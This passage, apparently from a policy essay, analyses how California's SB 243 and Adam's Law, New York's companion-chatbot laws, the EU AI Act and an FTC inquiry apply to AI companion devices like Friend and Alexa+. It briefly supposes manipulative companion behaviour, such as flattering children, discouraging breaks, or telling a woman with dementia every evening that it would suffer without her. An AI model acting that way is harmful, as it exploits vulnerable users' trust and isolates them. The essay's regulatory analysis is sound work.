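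A kitchen speaker that only sets timers and plays music qualifies for the exclusion in SB 243. Friend doesn't, because it remembers its owner and its maker sells it as a confidant. Friend also fits the law's main definition of a companion chatbot, so SB 243 very likely covers it. ElliQ, which starts friendly conversations every day, probably doesn't qualify for the exclusion either.

Alexa+ is harder to classify because Amazon sells it as an assistant, but it remembers personal details and can adopt an empathetic tone. The law firm ZwillGen reads SB 243 as covering any system that can serve a user's social or emotional needs. On that reading, Alexa+ could lose the exclusion even if most owners use it only for tasks such as checking the weather. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts uncertainty about what counts as a "sustained" relationship.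 OpenAI's planned speaker would raise the same question. Calling it a productivity tool wouldn't settle that question, because the law's separate productivity exemption doesn't cover bots that people also use socially.

SB 243 imposes modest duties towards adult users. The company must disclose that the companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled, and someone who has bought an AI pendant usually knows. That test may do little to protect an owner with dementia who comes to believe the voice is a neighbour. The company must also refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The law does not require a written referral, so a spoken one should count, but it is unclear whether Nadia's remark about not seeing the point would trigger this duty.

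### What Adam's Law changes for children

The governor signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text, the law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 243, so it also excludes some speaker devices.

Companies must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. By default, those protections switch off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A pendant whose maker skipped the age check would lose its memory of earlier conversations with adults too, which gives the maker a strong reason to check. A company that bars children avoids most of the other duties.

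The law doesn't define "push notification". The first Friend's unprompted texts clearly look like push notifications, since they arrived as notifications on a phone. It is less clear whether the new model's spoken remarks count, although they interrupt a child at least as much. Regulators or courts should treat the two alike. The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively or discouraging breaks, which would limit what the device could say.

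*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. When a child faces a credible and imminent threat, the law's text requires the company either to notify a linked parent or to give the child an easy way to connect to a crisis line. A speaker that could place the call itself would suit the second option well. If the company notifies a parent, it must also keep, for at least three years, any record of the conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm. This would conflict with a promise to delete everything quickly.

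Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap in protections for known minors. When it takes effect in January 2027, it removes SB 243's special protections for them, including the reminder every three hours, but most of the replacements don't start until July. The crisis protocol for all users stays in force, and California's pause on chatbot toys will cover part of the gap.

### New York's two laws

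New York's notice rule covers adults as well as children, and JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* lists no exemption for speakers. Users can't sue under it, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

The newer law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, goes much further for under-18s. According to Fox Rothschild, it bans companions from suggesting that they are human or have a personal relationship with the user, making emotional appeals, and flattering the user. It also restricts unprompted emotional content. These rules cover much of what Friend is for, so it is hard to see how the pendant could comply without becoming a different product for teenagers.

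New York's chatbot safety law requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't need government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law. Colorado's requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong.

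### The EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the final guidelines allow companies to meet this duty with a spoken statement at the first interaction, but calling the product an "assistant" isn't enough. The guidelines also call for extra care when users may include children or older people.

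The Act does not require a notice when it is obvious that someone is dealing with an AI. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes this exception as limited. A maker might rely on it for a talking necklace, but the neighbour's six-year-old asked whether Nadia's was alive. The notice must meet accessibility requirements, as Pinsent Masons notes, so a line in a printed leaflet wouldn't be enough for a blind owner.

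This duty gives bystanders little protection. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains that it applies when a person and the AI communicate directly. Daniel was only talking to Nadia when her pendant captured his news, so he would have to rely on privacy law.

Article 5 bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to the same effect. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 added two more prohibitions to Article 5, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. These concern AI-generated sexual imagery and change little for AI companions.

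The requirement of significant harm makes the manipulation ban hard to use. A goodbye that keeps someone talking for another 80 seconds probably doesn't meet it. The case would be stronger against a device that told a woman with dementia every evening that it would suffer without her, if she then stopped seeing her family. Proving that the device caused this would still be difficult.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

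No US federal law deals specifically with companion devices, but the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and use what people tell their chatbots.

The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its orders can lead to a report or help with later cases, but they don't create new duties. The FTC did not send orders to Amazon, Friend or the toy makers, so the inquiry is better suited to studying chatbots on phones than always-on microphones.

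### Objections from industry and child-safety groups

Industry groups argue that the new state laws are vague and costly. Writing for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) argued in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that New York's subjective definitions would discourage useful AI for young people, and that the rules should cover under-13s instead of under-18s. The Business Council warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would apply to educational and research tools.

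Both groups were commenting on earlier versions. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I". But the complaint about vagueness is still partly justified. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. If a toy asks "Are you sad?" after a child cries, that could count as comfort or as a breach of the rule on unprompted emotional content. The attorney general could help by publishing examples, including spoken ones.

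Child-safety groups have mostly pushed for stronger rules. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supported New York's bill because it would hold companies responsible for features that simulate companionship. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) records that Children Now and Encode supported Adam's Law but wanted it strengthened, and that three other groups would support it only with amendments.

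But the bill became weaker in several respects. The June version required companies to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk of any of the harms it covered. The final version requires action only for a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and lets the company choose a crisis line instead of the parent. It also reduced independent audits from once a year to once every two years and removed punitive damages. OpenAI supported the law, but business groups had called the June version too prescriptive, and a start-up group had complained about disproportionate costs.

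Until 2032, the final law exempts companies from audits if their revenue was below $500 million the year before. That seems fair to a start-up with a few thousand customers, but it also means the maker of Friend probably won't need an independent audit for years. If the company allowed children to use the pendant, the law's other duties would still apply, including a risk assessment before releasing a new model. A cheaper requirement for small makers would be to have an outside tester hold a few long spoken conversations with the device and publish the recordings.
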